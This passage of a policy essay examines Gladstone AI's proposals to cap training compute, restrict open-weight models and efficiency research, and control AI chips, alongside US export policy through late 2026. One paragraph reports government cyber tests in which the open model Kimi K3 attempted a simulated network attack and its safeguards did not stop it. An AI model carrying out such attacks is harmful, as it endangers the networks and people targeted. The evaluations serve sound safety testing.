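Greg Allen, the Washington policy analyst who thought a compute cap extremely unlikely, told TIME that he sympathized with the concern about open models but asked whether a ban would just move the open-source community to Europe. China has since become a bigger problem for such a ban than Europe. In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that China got almost all its AI abilities from the United States, partly by using American open models, but by 2026 the best open models were Chinese.

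DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is one of them. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses on any one piece of text, and a token is a word or part of a word. The Decoder gives the model 49 billion active parameters, and SemiAnalysis reports more than 32 trillion training tokens:

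6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That estimate is at the top of Tier 3. The true figure may be above 10^25, which would put the model in Tier 4, because the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and any tokens beyond 32 trillion. Under Gladstone's example rules, an American company could not have published this model and perhaps could not have trained it. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it for free.

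In government tests, such models trail the leaders by months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of two. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. R Street Institute had put GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, an estimate that now looks too generous.

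The gap is narrower in hacking ability, where AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access, but their simulation had no active defenders. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that Z.ai's newer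 GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. The security firm Irregular, which ran the tests, had not recorded a better result from an open model.

These results make open weights more worrying and a US-only ban less useful. Criminals in America could download a Chinese model as easily as anyone else, and R Street expects developers in Jakarta or Nairobi to use whatever is available. A ban might also change less than either side suggests, because American companies mostly keep their best models closed already. Brooks notes that OpenAI approved the release of its open GPT-OSS model in 2025 partly because the model was behind the frontier, and that Meta has cited safety as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

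A US ban could still stop an American lab from publishing the weights of a frontier model. A single such release would eliminate the gap between closed and open models, which AISI values because it gives defenders with access to closed models some months to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools.

China may also have its own reasons to restrict open models. In July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought tighter Chinese rules might be imminent as models like GLM-5.2 caught up. In September, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were about to discuss AI safety. Parallel restrictions in both countries would answer much of Allen's objection, but neither government had committed to them.

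### Blocking research on efficiency

Better algorithms weaken any limit on compute, so Gladstone suggested, according to TIME, that the new agency explore blocking the publication of research that improves algorithmic efficiency. Its examples of worrying research included FlashAttention, which arranges a model's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data, and DPO, a simpler way to train a model on human preferences. It also listed AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model set itself tasks and carry them out, which suggests that Gladstone was concerned about more than training efficiency. All three came from outside the major labs, so licences for those labs would not have covered them.

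Scientific secrecy has worked before. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding research on nuclear fission in 1940. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite after a faulty measurement and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

But Szilard had to persuade a small community that feared a common enemy. AI research involves many thousands of people in competing companies and countries, and some of the important efficiency work now comes from China. DeepSeek published the design of V4 Pro, which uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor on very long texts. The design saves computation in running the model, not training it, but an American publication rule could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing either kind of improvement.

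Gladstone conceded that blocking such research might be unfeasible and might harm the US AI industry. Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought the proposal went too far. Methods like FlashAttention also make small models cheaper for universities and start-ups, so the restriction would burden many people who have no prospect of building anything dangerous.

### The First Amendment

Both kinds of restriction would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher, who think the government should restrict dangerous models, expect courts to protect algorithms but not weights.

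Mark and Scher rely partly on a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein could not publish without a government licence. The courts treated its source code as speech because researchers used it to communicate ideas. The federal appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that only a computer reads. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, since engineers do not discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers. They see the code that trains a model as closer to source code because people write and read it. A critic could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, which is hard to separate from expression. The Bernstein ruling is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

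If a court did protect weights as speech, Mark and Scher think a licensing system for their release could still survive. The agency would need clear standards and would have to decide promptly, justify any refusal and allow an appeal to the courts. A flat ban would be riskier because courts presume that outright bans on publishing speech are unconstitutional. That presumption favours licensing over the criminal ban that Gladstone wanted authorities to consider. But an open developer cannot qualify under Tier 3, so a judge might see it as a ban too.

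Restrictions on research would face a much harder test. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court did block a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published the information. A paper on how to make training somewhat cheaper is much less likely to cause immediate damage than bomb instructions. Mark and Scher also conclude that an agency would need new legislation from Congress to impose either kind of restriction.

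### Federal policy and tiered release

Congress has passed no such law. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan instead encourages open models because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, organizations with sensitive data can run them privately, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also calls for the United States to have leading open models.

The government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which officials presented to companies in August 2026, covers only closed models and does not restrict open ones after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials therefore review only models that a developer can still monitor and withdraw. A day after the Axios report, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

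Voluntary reviews would do little about Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials have considered making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches, putting the developers on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, or advising against using the models. Any of these measures might keep American companies from using Chinese models, but criminals could still download them.

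Under tiered release, an alternative to both a ban and unrestricted publication, the assessed risk of a model determines how widely its developer may share it. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, rejects the choice between open and closed but accepts that nobody can contain a model after release. A developer might first offer access only through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them once defenders had prepared for what the model could do. Members of Congress have proposed a stricter version, which according to Brooks would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or even download others.

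A tiered system is close to Edouard Harris's stated long-term aim. He told VentureBeat that nobody yet knew how to measure how dangerous someone could make an open model, and that he wanted to learn how so that open releases could continue safely. A tiered system would preserve more research and commercial use than a ban, but it depends on that measurement. It would also be fragile, because one leak from the vetted researchers would make a model public, and a foreign lab outside the system could publish an equivalent within months.

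## Controls on AI chips and their supply chain

A government can enforce a limit on training compute only if it knows who has enough chips to exceed it, so Gladstone also proposed controls on the chips. According to TIME, the Action Plan describes regulating the spread of AI hardware as perhaps the "most important requirement" for long-term safety from AI.

### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone can copy a model or a training program for almost nothing, but very few factories can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan, with memory from firms such as SK Hynix in South Korea. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the circuits, using optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Nearly all of these firms are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

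Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Gladstone's follow-up to the Action Plan, Harris and Harris (2025) considered how the United States might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task. Everyone they consulted thought China would notice such a project from its energy use. American intelligence could presumably spot a Chinese project in the same way.

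ASML's machines are so complex that they need a full-time team from the company to keep them working, so the Dutch government could hamper a foreign factory even after a sale by withdrawing the engineers. Finished chips don't need this support, so a buyer abroad can use them for years, and the United States cannot recall them. Gladstone wanted controls early because it regarded the spread of chips, and of the ability to make them, as permanent.

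### The proposed measures

The executive branch would start with interim export controls on the AI supply chain. Harris and colleagues say these controls should preserve the government's freedom to respond to risks it cannot predict. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so the controls would tighten an existing policy and require no new law.

Gladstone also suggested that the government explore granting export licences only for chips with technology that showed whether they were being used in a large training run. The government could then check whether foreign developers were obeying the compute cap.

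Gladstone's plan would require cloud providers to report on their customers, because a developer can rent chips instead of buying them. A provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. By Nesov's rule of thumb, 10,000 H100s rented for a month could supply about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a ban in Gladstone's example. A customer could avoid notice by renting from several providers under different names, and a company with its own data centre would not appear in the reports. In January 2024, a month before Gladstone delivered its plan, the Commerce Department had proposed a similar duty for American cloud providers with foreign customers.

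In the longer term, the United States and its allies would run an AI Supply Chain Control Regime to limit the spread of advanced AI technology. An International AI Agency would monitor and verify countries' compliance with the agreed safeguards, much as inspectors do for nuclear material. Part of the allied regime already existed, since the Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

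Gladstone saw a danger that overly strict controls would give foreign buyers more reason to develop their own chips, and that the United States would then lose its influence over the supply chain. According to Mowshowitz, this is why the plan stops short of more intrusive monitoring. Gladstone also accepted that better algorithms could eventually defeat chip controls, as they could a compute cap.

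### What chips can reveal about their location and use

Location verification can work by timing a signal. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The method is much better at confirming that a chip is in its approved location than at finding a missing one. A slow reply may be due to a congested network, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline. Someone who extracted the key could also reply from a different place than the chip.

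A location check reveals nothing about who is using the chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore passes it easily.

Monitoring how people use chips is harder. A chip could record how many operations it performs and how much data it exchanges with other chips. Thousands of chips working in step for weeks would suggest a large training run. But serving a popular model to millions of users also keeps thousands of chips busy, and reinforcement learning makes training and serving even harder to tell apart, because the model generates huge numbers of answers during training. The owner has physical possession of the chips and may be able to falsify the records. Even accurate records would show only the amount of compute, not what the resulting model could do. In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown were still "years away".

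Location verification is closer to use. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended exploring it, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country its chips were in. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the bill's methods as inspections of data centres, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests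 for comment, so this claim rests on Foster's word, though the software Reuters described makes it believable.

The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement and could choose the method, so it could require only periodic inspections and no signals from the chips. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

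### US policy since 2022

The first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so needed no licence. The Commerce Department extended the requirement to both chips a year later, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

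In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, while many other countries faced a cap. Harris and Harris put the cap at 50,000 advanced chips for some countries, and noted that orders of fewer than 1,700 did not count towards it. They thought this exemption suited Chinese buyers, who had often ordered through networks of subsidiaries. Like Gladstone's proposed supply-chain regime, the rule sorted countries by trust, but Washington imposed it on its allies instead of negotiating it with them. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

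Policy on direct sales to China then changed repeatedly. The administration stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026. These terms differed greatly from Gladstone's proposal, since the main condition was a payment and the chips did not need a function for reporting how they were used.

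The latest change concerns rented chips. McQue reported for NPR in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that Chinese companies could still use advanced chips remotely despite restrictions on physical sales. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

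The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms this kind of access. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response.

The new rule will take effect in mid-February 2027, so the gap is still open in December 2026. Gladstone had identified the problem of rented compute almost three years earlier, but it proposed that cloud providers report each large customer to the government. The new rule instead relies on officials finding out whom a data centre serves before they license its chips.

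### Smuggling and Chinese production

Export controls have slowed China but have not cut off its supply of AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

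Even the lowest figure is a serious problem for Gladstone's 18-month breakout timeline, under which an actor could have only about 1,100 H100s. With 10,000 similar chips in one place, training a GPT-4 equivalent would take about two months. Controls that let some chips through can still put a competitor at a disadvantage at the frontier, where developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot keep a country from reproducing an older model.

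Chinese companies have also used legal loopholes. Harris and Harris describe how some obtained restricted chips from TSMC through subsidiaries and shell companies that were not on the US blacklist. They also cite a SemiAnalysis report that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had two factories connected by a bridge that carried silicon wafers between them. The factories were in effect a single plant, but only one of them was on the blacklist.

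Chinese production is growing from a low base. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Harris and Harris estimated that TSMC could package the equivalent of about 11 million H100s a year. Even if their figure is several times too high, TSMC's capacity would far exceed Huawei's output. Harris and Harris also cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who said US chip controls were the main limit on Chinese progress. In testimony to the House science committee, Tim Fist argued that DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips gives the United States leverage.

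Gladstone's warning about foreign chip industries has some support too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them, but the episode suggests how Chinese buyers might react to chips that openly did. However, China was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of its progress.

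### Why China would agree

Gladstone's final stage depends on other countries accepting the limits. Mowshowitz objected that the plan does not explain why China would join a regime that allies had built to contain it. He thought a strict compute cap would also make it harder to go ahead without China, because it would keep American developers from staying far enough ahead to make China's choices irrelevant. The only way around this would be to cut off almost all of China's chip supply, which is unlikely given the evidence on smuggling.

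The Chinese government would also suffer if a developer lost control of an advanced system. The United States could offer China legal access to good chips in return for monitoring, which is roughly what Gladstone's export licences would do. That offer becomes less valuable as Huawei's chips improve, and China would have to trust American hardware inside its own data centres. Verification would need technology that both governments could inspect, which does not yet exist.

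### Gladstone's 2025 report

By April 2025 the Harris brothers had largely given up on this part of their plan. They wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cited Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up as reasons for distrust. They still wanted research on chips that could verify an agreement without relying on trust, but as an option for later.

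Their advice on export controls is a tougher version of the Action Plan's. They would replace blacklists of banned companies with lists of approved ones, so that a new shell company would start without access. They would also ban broader categories of chips, arguing that Chinese engineers had repeatedly built useful clusters from older and mixed hardware. Both changes would close gaps, but they would also give China more reason to replace American suppliers, a risk the Action Plan warned about.

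The purpose of the controls changed more. The Action Plan aimed to slow the race between developers, including American ones. The 2025 report recommends that the United States delay China's progress, secure its own labs and then advance towards a superintelligence it can control. The report keeps some of the earlier caution by recommending that leaders be able to halt the project if control looks too difficult. But it treats a substantial lead over China as the condition for everything else, which is hard to reconcile with a low cap on American training.

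Data-centre security gets far more attention than before. The brothers toured a large data centre with former special forces soldiers in November 2024. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one attack from their report that might cost $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The report withholds the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It says a cheap modification would block the simplest versions of the attack.

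The report also found weaknesses in the United States' own supply chain. Chinese factories make many of the transformers and other electrical parts that American data centres need, and Harris and Harris expected China to delay deliveries if the race became close. TSMC's factory in Arizona could produce millions of AI chips a year, but almost all the packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, took place in Taiwan. An Arizona packaging plant was due to be finished in 2028, with about a tenth of TSMC's planned capacity for that year. The brothers wanted the government to support domestic packaging with purchase guarantees. They also wanted it to plan new data centres with intelligence agencies from the start, because builders cannot add the strongest protections afterwards.
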